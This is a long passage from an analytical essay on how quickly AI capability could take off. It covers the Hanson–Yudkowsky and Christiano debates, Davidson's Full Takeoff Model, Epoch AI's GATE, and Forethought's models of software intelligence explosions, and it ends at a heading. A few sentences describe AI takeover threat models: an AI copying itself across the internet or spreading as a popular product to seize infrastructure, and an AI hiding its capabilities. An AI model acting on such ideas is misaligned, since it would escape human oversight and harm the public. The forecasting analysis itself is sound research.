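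Bostrom replies that a project may focus all its effort on improving one system, while the world spreads its effort over everything people want. If the rest of the world were 10,000 times as large as the project but devoted only one part in 100,000 of its effort to comparable AI, the project would do ten times as much of the relevant work as everyone else combined.

This reply is strongest while few other people are working on AI. Once AI is obviously valuable, investors and governments can redirect effort towards it. Several developers already use chips on a comparable scale, so a leader would have to outgrow other projects that are just as focused. As Tomasik says, any rich group close behind could also get extra hardware and copies of AI researchers.

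Trade makes it even harder for a project to outgrow the rest of the world, because it helps the project grow but also helps its trading partners. Suppose a project makes up 1 unit of a world economy of 100, and its trade with everyone else creates gains of 2 units a year, which the two sides split evenly. In the first year the project doubles, while the rest of the world grows by about 1%. But once the project is as large as the rest of the world, equal gains mean equal growth rates, so it can't pull ahead. If it stops trading to keep the gains to itself, it has to produce all its own chips, power and machinery.

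The limit depends heavily on the even split. If all growth came from trade and the project always kept a fraction s of the gains, its share of world output would approach s. It could approach 90% of the world economy by keeping 90% of the gains. The only supplier of cheap expert labour might get terms like these, but a supplier with a close rival probably couldn't, since customers would go to the rival. (RAND researchers later model an economic version of this kind of dominance.)

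A developer can also trade without sharing its methods. It can sell access to its AI, spend the revenue on chips and keep its best research tools for itself. This combines UberTool's secrecy with Hall's advice to trade, although rivals can still learn something from the products.

Finally, an AI might not need to outgrow the economy to take control of it. Tomasik thinks that even a human-level AI that could copy itself across the internet might seize control of human infrastructure, and he finds this more plausible than rapid self-improvement. A good way to spread would be to become a useful product that many people install, so trade might be the first stage of a takeover.

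### Christiano's criterion for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano took up the case for gradual change in *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018). He expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so even a four-year doubling, or growth of 19% a year, would be extraordinary. Christiano thinks fairly weak AI will have transformed the world before anyone builds powerful AGI. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

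Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of an invention usually comes first. Before anyone has AI that is great at improving AI, somebody will have AI that is mediocre at it. If the mediocre version spreads, the leading project's rivals, suppliers and customers will already be using it when that project gets the great one. The project would then have to outgrow a world economy that was already growing much faster because of AI.

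The blog post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows that a takeoff that is gradual by this criterion could still be very abrupt. Suppose that AI can fully replace human workers, that human output stays at 1 and that AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within one year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. In the four years before that, AI output rises from 1/81 to 1, so the total almost doubles, and ordinary growth in human output, which the example leaves out, would make up the difference. The takeoff therefore counts as gradual, even though AI goes from about 1% of the economy to half of it in four years.

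Tripling every year is close to the dividing line. If AI output instead rose tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling would start when AI output was only an eighth of human output. AI would have added little growth before then, so the takeoff would count as fast.

If the leader's AI output grows at the same rate as everyone else's, a six-month lead makes it 1.7 times its nearest rival's when output triples every year, and 3.2 times when output grows tenfold a year. A 1.7-fold advantage over one rival is valuable, but it is probably not enough to overpower all the rivals and the human economy together.

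However, world output is an imperfect guide to what a leading laboratory can do. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* reports two of Yudkowsky's objections. Regulators may keep useful products such as self-driving cars off the market for years, and an AI that wants to take over may hide how capable it is. Either would keep AI's progress out of the growth figures without slowing the leader. A project might also gain a decisive advantage during the four-year doubling, since developing a new weapon or launching a cyberattack doesn't require a large share of world output.

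Yudkowsky also doubts that a slightly worse version has to come first. He points out that no weaker nuclear bomb came before the first one as a warning. He adds that humans have about four times as many neurons as chimpanzees, which have roughly four times as many as rhesus monkeys, but only the step to humans led to science and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could leave easy improvements unused for a long time, whereas AI companies are looking for anything that makes their products more useful. The disagreement matters for the race because a large, easy improvement that everybody else has overlooked could turn a small lead into a decisive one.

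A slow takeoff can also start early or late. In a discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come further in the future.

### How the predictions have fared

The 2023 essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges each prediction by whose followers would have been more surprised by the 15 years after the debate. It concludes that Hanson "probably does a little better".

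| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Who did better by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Probably | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky, on weak evidence |
| Can AI systems easily exchange what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
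| Do improvements to one AI help other projects? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than compute? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Not much | Yes | Too unclear to call |

The answers about sharing and compute matter most to whether a lone project could outgrow the world. Most developers now use neural networks, largely of one design, the transformer, so an improvement made in one laboratory often works in another.

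In the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, some readers disputed the essay's verdict on exchanging what AIs have learned. One objected that developers mostly train new language models from scratch, and that averaging two models works only if they shared a starting point and their early training. Another answered that hobbyists were already transferring GPT-4's abilities to smaller models by training them on text GPT-4 had generated. The hobbyists' method is more relevant to a race, because followers can use it without the leader's help.

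One commenter compared progress in algorithms and compute between 2012 and 2020. By one estimate, algorithms became about 44 times as efficient (between five and six doublings), while the compute used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold (more than 13 doublings). Another commenter objected that the 44-fold figure comes from one specific measure and does not show a general improvement in algorithms. A defender of Yudkowsky's view argued that researchers in 2008 could have built a small GPT model within a year if they had been given the recipe, but would have needed many years to reach GPT-3 if they had been given only today's chips. Even if this is right, they would still have had to build a supercomputer, which is far more than a desktop in a basement.

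One commenter judged that Yudkowsky had the advantage on short timelines and very general AI designs, and Hanson on compute, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. Events in 2025 fit this division. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome Yudkowsky had given a probability of more than 16% in a 2021 disagreement with Christiano. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, counts this as a correct prediction, but it is evidence about the speed of progress and only weak evidence about whether one project can keep the gains. OpenAI splits its compute roughly evenly between running models and research, which is much closer to Hall's trading AI than to UberTool. But AI developers also use their own systems to speed up their research, as Yudkowsky expected.

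Yudkowsky's local takeoff could still happen if a different kind of AI replaces language models. The 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1* expects a future approach to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. The takeoff would then probably be sharp and local even without recursive self-improvement, and someone other than today's leaders might start it. The essay acknowledges that this view is unusual and that language models have developed very differently.

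## Davidson's compute-centred model of takeoff

In 2023 Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate how many years the feedback from better AI would take, which the arguments between Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano had not established. His Full Takeoff Model starts from assumptions about spending on chips and research, and simulates AI progress step by step. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also by Epoch AI, describes a website where visitors can enter their own assumptions.

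Davidson defines takeoff as the climb from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks. A task counts as automated only if organisations would find it profitable to use AI for it and could make the necessary changes within a year. He weights each task by the total pay people earned for doing it in 2020. He put the AI of 2023 below 1% on this scale, and estimated that AI at 20% could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

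### From a quantity of compute to a share of tasks

Davidson's best guess is that 10³⁶ FLOP would have been enough to train AGI with the methods of 2020, if experts had two to five years to work out how to use it. That is about 330 billion times the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that developers had already used in a training run. He adapts his range of possible values from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" framework, which compares AI training with the human brain. In Davidson's model, the only effect of better methods is to reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so effective compute can represent all progress.

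His best guess for AI that could do 20% of the tasks is 10³² FLOP, or 10,000 times less. He calls the ratio between the two amounts the effective FLOP gap, and considers anything from ten to 100 million plausible. The evidence is weak and points in different directions:

- GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cover the distance, which would make the gap about 90,000.
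- Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about 5 extra IQ points. Extrapolating boldly, a brain ten times as large would gain 120 points, which suggests a gap of only ten to a hundred.
- Some tasks may require training in which the AI works for months on each example instead of seconds. The gap would then be more than 100,000.
- Firms may have to reorganise a whole job before AI can do part of it. AI good enough to make this worthwhile might be nearly good enough to do the entire job, so the gap would be smaller.

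### The equations and the three loops

The model follows the effective compute E of the largest training run in the world:

E = S × H × M.

S is the efficiency of software, H is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and M is the money spent on compute for the run. E determines x, the share of tasks that AI can perform, and a higher x then speeds up the growth of S, H and M:

- **Software research.** Each doubling of cumulative research spending brings about 1.25 doublings of S. In the terms used earlier, the returns to software research r are 1.25. AI adds to the research effort as it takes over more tasks.
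- **Hardware research.** Each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research brings about five doublings of H. AI helps here too.
- **Spending.** AI increases world output, so the same share of output pays for a larger training run.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines labour, capital and effective compute, and all three treat automation similarly. For example, if AI takes over half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each, so total output doubles as long as AI keeps pace. If AI workers become extremely numerous, output can rise by up to another factor of four before the human tasks limit it.

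Automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)³. The multiple is 1.25 to 2 at 20% automation, 2 to 8 at 50%, and 4 to 64 at 75%. The exponent of 3 reflects Davidson's best guess about how much the remaining tasks limit the gains from automation, and corresponds to an elasticity of substitution σ of two thirds.

Physical equipment is another limit. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional machinery would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the equivalent of machinery is chips for running experiments, so the model includes an experiment bottleneck, though there is little evidence behind it.

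The hardware loop starts slowly despite its high returns. If growth in annual spending on chip research suddenly rises from 5% to 17% a year, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach a growth rate of even 10% a year. The model also includes a delay because factories may need upgrading before they can make the new chips. Better algorithms avoid this delay because they can run on existing chips.

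### One run with the default inputs

At the start of the default run, people do nearly all the research. Their spending on software research grows about 20% a year, and their effort in hardware research grows about 4%. Once AI can automate 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" to its potential. Human effort then grows 25% a year in software research and 17% in hardware research, while global spending on AI chips doubles about every three years.

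The largest training run's share of the world's chips also grows until it reaches a cap. Davidson writes that this share would triple every year, but the growth rate he gives, 72% compounded continuously, would only about double it, and his totals fit a doubling.

In Davidson's model, AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks by around 2039. AI research is slightly easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI may already be doing a larger share of it by then, perhaps 40%. Over the next five years, effective compute in the largest training run grows 10,000-fold, an average of 6.3-fold a year. With human investment alone, the same growth would take about twelve years. Progress speeds up throughout, and the curve for software is almost vertical by 2044, when AI could automate every cognitive task.

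In the default run, training compute is much scarcer than inference compute. Davidson calculates that by the time anyone trains AGI, the world's chips could run about 10 trillion copies of it. Developers could use some of this surplus to let a weaker AI think longer or try many answers. The default run leaves out this option, which would bring full automation forward by about five years.

### Results and the inputs behind them

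Because the inputs are so uncertain, Davidson also reports 10,000 runs with values drawn at random from ranges around his best guesses. He redraws any combination that implies AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This reduces the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000, which is one reason the median takeoff is shorter than in the default run. Davidson then adjusts the results by judgement. The table shows the length of takeoff at various points in the simulated and adjusted distributions.

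| Probability that takeoff is shorter | Simulations | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

Davidson's own distribution is wider than the model's in both directions. He adds about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because ability might jump suddenly, and otherwise makes takeoff about 30% longer to allow for delays that the model omits. If takeoff starts at 20% of the tasks in software and hardware research, instead of 20% of the economy, his median is five years.

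In the simulations, the median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks is 2043, with a 10% chance before 2030 and a 20% chance after 2070. Epoch AI's online description gives slightly different medians, 2045 for the date and 3.6 years for the takeoff.

The most important input is the compute needed to train AGI, followed by the gap. When Davidson lowers the median training requirement from about 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median date moves from 2043 to 2034 and the median takeoff falls from 2.9 to 1.7 years. Takeoff gets shorter partly because an AGI that is easy to train leaves room for only a small gap. The largest training run would also still use a small share of the world's chips when takeoff began, so a developer could cross much of the gap just by using a larger share.

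The penalty for adding researchers who work in parallel and the returns to software research are next in importance. Davidson then lists how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how much unautomated tasks slow research, and how far extra thinking time can replace training.

A wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner if the compute needed for AGI stays the same. The 20% mark then takes less compute to reach, so useful AI starts helping with research earlier. A forecast of slow takeoff can therefore go with an early date for AGI, contrary to Yudkowsky's impression that people who forecast slow takeoff expect AGI later.

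Davidson uses the same mechanism to argue against a takeoff that lasts decades. AI that adds trillions of dollars a year to the economy would attract enormous investment and speed up research, so developers would probably train AGI within about ten years unless it required an extreme amount of compute. He also notes that AI took decades to go from weak to expert human play in chess, Go and draughts, which is evidence for a slow takeoff. His possible explanations are that investment in those games grew more slowly, that AI did not speed up its own development, and that ability varies much less among paid professionals than among all players.

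In the full version of his study, *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson also applies Christiano's measure, which compares successive doublings of world output. He calls takeoff fast if one doubling takes at most a quarter as long as the one before, and slow if it takes at least half as long. His best guess is in between, with a couple of doublings that each take a third or a quarter as long as the last. But he also sees a more than 20% chance of a doubling that takes less than an eighth as long, so the model does not settle Christiano's dispute with Yudkowsky.

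### What a reviewer disputed

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* contains one reviewer's objections to the model, the most serious of which concern the gap. The reviewer argues that the range of human skill within one field is poor evidence of the gap's size, because the gap depends on how much harder some tasks are for AI than others. AI had already passed the best people in some fields before it could do anything useful in others. The reviewer also treats several of Davidson's estimates as lower bounds, and so would use the largest of them instead of something near the average. That would make the gap wider and takeoff slower.

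The reviewer suggested picturing the problem as a landscape of tasks that rising AI ability gradually floods. Davidson's published summary contains this picture but keeps 10,000 as the best guess.

Another objection is to multiplying S by H, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The reviewer calculates that moving from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would make this one improvement worth about 150 times more than it would be under a fixed multiplier. Three such improvements would together be worth several million times more. This would bring AGI much closer, but the calculation extrapolates from small experiments across twelve orders of magnitude, and no experiment has tested whether the pattern continues that far.

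Delays in deploying new methods also limit acceleration, as Forethought's generation time does. Davidson represents some of the practical difficulty of adopting AI by choosing a smaller gap. The reviewer replies that a smaller gap may produce a takeoff of similar length but a very different course of events. Davidson acknowledges that the model ignores deployment delays. He expects them to be shorter in AI research and chip production than in products for the public, which face more regulation and distrust.

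The reviewer also wanted a test of whether the model, started in 2012, could predict the next ten years. Even a successful prediction would be weak evidence, because Davidson fitted some inputs to the same period. The reviewer thought a new training or prompting technique might lead to AGI within a few years, sooner than the model allows, but expected a slower takeoff than Davidson's if the model's general approach was right. Davidson gives only about a 6% probability to a substantial jump near the human range, defined as more than ten years of earlier progress happening at once.

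### GATE: choosing how much to invest

Davidson sets the growth of investment by hand. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's paper on its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates it instead. In the model, a single planner decides how much the world consumes and how much it invests in chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. The planner tries to give a typical household the best possible consumption over time and, in the basic version, knows how automation will proceed.

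The research equation has the same form as Forethought's, with spending in place of labour. Software efficiency S grows at the rate

θ × S^(−β) × I^λ,

where I is spending on software research, θ is a constant, and β and λ play the same roles as before. Hardware follows the same rule with its own values, and both slow down as they approach a maximum. Total effective compute C then changes by

dC/dt = g × C − δ × C + N × S,

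where g is the growth rate of S, N is the compute of newly installed chips, and δ is the share of chips that wear out or become obsolete, about 30% a year. Better software improves the entire stock, while better hardware improves only new chips.

Buying chips faster costs more per chip. GATE's formula raises the average price by a factor of ((1 + u)^χ − 1) / (χu), where u measures how quickly the stock expands and χ how steeply costs rise. If χ is 3, for example, chips would cost about 10% more than the basic price when the world's stock grows by 10% in a year, and 2.3 times the basic price when it doubles in a year. The paper recommends values of χ above 2, partly because chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production.

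In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can automate rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If automation went from 20% to 100% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, each tenfold increase would automate another 20% of tasks. Using more compute at inference also makes a model more capable, but only up to a limit. In the paper's example, running a model trained on 10³⁰ FLOP with 100 times the usual inference compute makes it as capable as one trained on 10³¹ FLOP.

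The planner starts investing long before AI earns much. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) reports that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Even with cautious assumptions about research, the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, output grows by 6% to 60% a year, which is 2 to 20 times the recent rate of 3%.

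Epoch AI warns against taking these figures as precise predictions. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic in its announcement. Real investors don't know that full automation will work. GATE has an option in which the planner is unsure whether automation will stop partway, and so invests more cautiously. Another option reduces the return the planner expects from research, to represent firms that underinvest because competitors share the benefits. The main result is therefore better evidence of how much investment could be worthwhile than of how much will happen.

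In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, the reviewer Ryan Greenblatt says GATE better models how AI revenue pays for more chip factories. But he thinks it effectively leaves out AI that does research faster or better than people. He also asks whether AI could greatly speed up the building of factories, or even bypass the existing chip industry. When he ran the model, its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation.

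The equations support much of this criticism. Research in GATE depends on money spent, so a cheaper or more capable AI researcher does not directly increase the progress made per dollar. In Davidson's model, automation directly multiplies research effort. The GATE paper defends its choice as simpler and says that users can adjust λ to represent more or less automated research. Users can also manually lower the cost of expanding chip production, but nothing in the model makes that cost fall as AI improves.

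Greenblatt also points out that GATE has no separate compute for experiments, although he thinks developers use more compute for research than for training or useful inference. The paper lists other omissions, including a shortage of training data and the difference between work on a computer and work that needs a robot. It suggests that future versions explicitly model limits on energy and chip manufacturing capacity.

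### How the 2023 inputs look now

Davidson's assumptions about software progress were cautious even in 2023. Most measurements he cited had efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he assumed 2.5 years for AGI training. He estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years. Epoch AI's later best guess is that the training compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, which means efficiency doubles about every three and a half months. Even the low end of its range, one doubling a year, is much faster than Davidson assumed.

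Compute has also grown quickly. Davidson's assumptions about spending, chip prices and the share of chips used in the largest training run together imply that physical compute in that run multiplies by about 3.2 each year after "wake-up", and by about 1.6 once the share reaches its cap. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year over 2024 and 2025. Total compute is not the same as compute in one run, but this growth came sooner and was faster than the gradual increase in the model.

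Investment has probably also grown faster than the model assumed. In 2023 Davidson put AI investment in the tens of billions of dollars and assumed that spending on chips would double every three years. At that rate, even $90 billion would have grown to only about $140 billion in two years. GATE's 50-fold comparison implies that the world was already investing about 0.2% of its output in compute in early 2025, or roughly $200 billion. The definitions differ, so the two totals are only roughly comparable.

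Faster growth before takeoff makes an earlier takeoff more likely, but not necessarily a shorter one. Davidson thought in 2023 that the largest training run could increase its share of the world's chips by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and that only a factor of 10 to 100 would remain by 2030. A developer that has already made these increases can't repeat them to cross the gap.

### From the world's largest run to one team

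The Full Takeoff Model includes the largest training run but doesn't represent the rivals of the developer that carries it out. It has one level of software for the whole world and adds up everyone's research, as though all discoveries were immediately available to whoever trains the largest model. GATE goes further, because its planner controls all investment. The GATE paper acknowledges that the model therefore cannot represent market power, competition in investment or a developer's decision to hold back a system.

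The model can still be used to estimate roughly how far a compute advantage puts a leader ahead of a follower with the same software. Suppose the follower's largest run has half the leader's effective compute. The follower would be about four and a half months behind at the default takeoff's average pace of 6.3-fold growth a year, and almost eleven months behind at the slower pace without AI research. In the median simulation, software alone doubles about every ten weeks one year before full automation, so the follower would then be at most about ten weeks behind.

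The width of the gap also affects how much that follower's AI can do. On GATE's straight-line mapping from 20% to 100% of tasks, a follower with half the leader's effective compute can do 6 percentage points fewer tasks if the gap is 10,000-fold, and 24 points fewer if it is tenfold. A narrow gap could therefore briefly turn an ordinary difference in chips into a large difference in ability.

If the leader keeps its software secret, the follower is further behind, but the model cannot be used to calculate by how much. In his full report, Davidson expects a fast takeoff to leave less time for progress to spread, so fewer developers would matter and one would be more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The simulations do not test this argument about rivalry.

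Davidson also expects the largest run to use about 10% of the world's AI compute within a few years of "wake-up". In 2024, only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute went to the final training runs of released models. If a developer kept to that proportion and used a tenth of the world's AI compute for its final run, its R&D as a whole would need roughly all of the world's AI compute. Either the developer would have to devote far more of its budget to the final run, or the largest run would have to stay much smaller than Davidson assumed.

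## Forethought's models with a fixed stock of chips

In Davidson's 2023 model, chips, spending and software all grow at once, so its results don't show how far software could accelerate alone. Davidson then studied that case in two Forethought papers, keeping the stock of chips constant. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson work out under what conditions progress would keep speeding up. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate how much progress would follow. Both papers start at the point where AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. Keeping chips constant is a cautious assumption, because developers would probably go on buying them.

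### When each doubling takes less time than the last

Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Doubling the efficiency of AI software takes two papers, so after two months the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

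Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers, and that the number keeps rising by half each time. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, the third takes even less, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is a doubling in the number of papers each time, because twice the workforce writes twice as many papers in the same time.

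The same reasoning gives a condition on the returns to software research, r:

1. By the definition of r, one doubling of software efficiency takes 1/r doublings of cumulative research effort, which multiply the total effort so far by 2^(1/r).
2. The total grows by this factor at every doubling of efficiency, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who do twice as much work per month.
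4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before.

This ratio is below 1 whenever r is above 1 or, equivalently, the feedback exponent is above 1. The table starts with a doubling time of 30 days.

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 40 days | 30 days | 26 days |
| Third | 54 days | 30 days | 22 days |
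| Fourth | 73 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Fifth | 98 days | 30 days | 16 days |
| Total for ten doublings (1,024-fold) | 4.4 years | 10 months | 5.3 months |

At r = 1.3, efficiency would become infinite after about 200 days. At r = 0.7, progress slows over time, but efficiency still rises 32-fold in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson consider that roughly comparable to today's yearly progress from chips and software together. An r below 1 therefore doesn't rule out a year of fast progress.

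The table exaggerates the effect of r, because it assumes that ten researchers achieve as much in one month as one researcher does in ten. Davidson and Houlden allow for duplicated work and for the part of research that depends on experiments. In their version, the ratio between successive doubling times is 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Their median for p is 0.3, so at r = 1.3 each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, instead of 15%.

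### How Forethought estimates r

Estimating r requires two growth rates, one for software efficiency and one for the research effort behind it. The best data come from computer vision. Eth and Davidson use an analysis by Epoch AI, which measures research effort by counting researchers who published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The central estimate of r is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4.

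Epoch AI's estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson also compare the typical improvement in algorithms of all kinds, 28% a year, with growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7% a year. The comparison implies an r of about 4, but they warn that the assumptions behind it are especially doubtful.

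None of these figures measures what would happen if AI systems did the research with a fixed stock of chips, so Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4 and adjust it in steps.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient training can produce more capable AI as well as cheaper AI | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other improvements after the main training add to the gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
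| Compute for experiments stops growing | Judgement | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for easy gains at ever larger scales of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns fall further before full automation arrives | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 comes from a second measurement of image recognition. OpenAI tracked the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every nine.

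The weakest step is probably the one from AI that needs less computing power to AI that is more capable. In these models, software "doubles" when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden therefore have to judge how many extra copies a smarter AI is worth. They draw on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. They give more weight to the experiments but settle on 2. With 1.7, the same adjustments give a final value of about 1.0, the border between acceleration and slowdown. When they leave out capability gains altogether, they get a value between 1 and 2, but that calculation also relies on rough adjustments.

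They allow r to range from 0.4 to 3.6 and treat equal proportional steps within that range as equally likely. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, which they round to a 60% chance of acceleration. The figure reflects their uncertainty about a value near 1, and a slightly lower median would bring it below 50%. Eth and Davidson's best guess with fixed chips is an r between 0.5 and 2, and they hesitantly put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%.

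### How much progress would follow

Davidson and Houlden describe research with the equations

growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β), with R = L^α × C^(1−α),

where S is the level of software, R is research input, C is compute for experiments and a is a constant. L is AI research labour, which rises in proportion to S. The exponent α determines how much research depends on labour rather than experiments, while λ and β again stand for duplicated work and for improvements getting harder to find. Their median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, so p = λα = 0.3 and r = λα/β = 1.2. The formula for R assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which Whitfill and Wu test with company data.

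Apart from r, two inputs matter most. One is the speed-up in AI progress when full automation arrives. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each human researcher. Research labour rises 900-fold, but progress speeds up much less, because some work is duplicated and experiments remain scarce. Their equation gives a factor of 30^0.3 (2.8) for the extra researchers and 30^0.5 (5.5) for the faster thinking, or about 15 in total. Their interviews with five AI researchers gave similar figures, about 10 from direct estimates of the speed-up and about 28 from estimates of its separate sources. The model uses a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They chose a low median partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

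The other input is how far software is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate that all the learning in a person's first 30 years takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, and they assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ FLOP. That would make human learning 10,000 times as efficient, though they allow for anything from 100 to a million times.

They think software could go well beyond that, partly because people see little data, much of it irrelevant to AI research, and because the brain cannot reuse the same connection strengths in different places as a transformer does. Multiplying their guesses for seven such factors gives a further gain of 10⁴ to 10¹⁴, but they reduce the upper end to 10¹⁰ because 10¹⁴ seems extremely high and some factors may overlap. The total possible gain is then 10⁶ to 10¹⁶, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress. They call this a "massive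 remaining uncertainty". For comparison, Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 rose a hundredfold in three years, and it has no example of a much larger gain over any period.

As software approaches its limit, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. Davidson and Houlden run the model many times with inputs drawn at random. For the speed-up, r and p, each doubling within the range is equally likely, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. For the distance to the limits, every value in the range is equally likely.

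| Total AI progress, at the recent rate | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They assume that half of recent progress came from software, so achieving three years of total progress through software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. They describe three years of total progress as the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, and equate each year with a tenfold increase in effective compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the yearly increase at more than 30-fold once improvements after the main training are included. Three years would then mean an increase of more than 27,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold, so the size of a "year of progress" depends heavily on which improvements are counted.

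With every input at its median, the model predicts a sudden jump in speed, little further acceleration and then a gradual slowdown, a pattern the headline figures don't show. Software progress starts at eight times the old rate. Only the first eight doublings speed it up, and the pace peaks just 16% above that starting level. The published rule gives about 26 software doublings in the first year, equal to slightly more than three years of total progress, whereas a steady pace of eight times the old rate would have given 32 doublings. Ten years of progress in one year requires a high r, distant limits and usually a larger initial jump.

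Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before full automation. Because this version starts earlier, it uses a higher median r of 1.7 and places the limits further away. They consider its results consistent with those of the main version. The chance of three years' progress in one year is similar, at 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress rises from 18% to 32%. Both versions assume that nobody slows the work down to understand new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks.

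### Retraining

A leading AI model takes about three months to train, so software could hardly double every few days if each improvement required training a new model. Eth and Davidson reply that a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before, all the runs together take less than eight months, however many there are. If each takes 90% as long, they take less than 20 months.

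Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, estimates how much this slows acceleration. With his median inputs, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which the developer uses to halve the training time, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where a single doubling would otherwise have been enough, it takes twice as long.

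The delay is much greater if full automation arrives before developers have shortened their training runs. In Davidson's simple simulation, retraining lengthens the explosion from about five months to 16 if the initial training run takes 100 days, and roughly doubles its length if the initial run takes 30 days. He concludes that if training still takes three months at the start, the explosion is unlikely to last less than ten months unless developers make large gains without retraining, such as through better prompting or more efficient ways of running existing models.

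When Davidson and Houlden add retraining to their model, the probabilities change by no more than two percentage points. But they assume that training time shrinks at the same rate as progress speeds up, and that the initial speed-up already accounts for retraining. In their median case, software at first doubles every 11 days, so it would double about nine times during a 100-day training run. Their figures for the first few months therefore depend on training runs already being short, or on improvements that don't require retraining.

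### Will past returns last?

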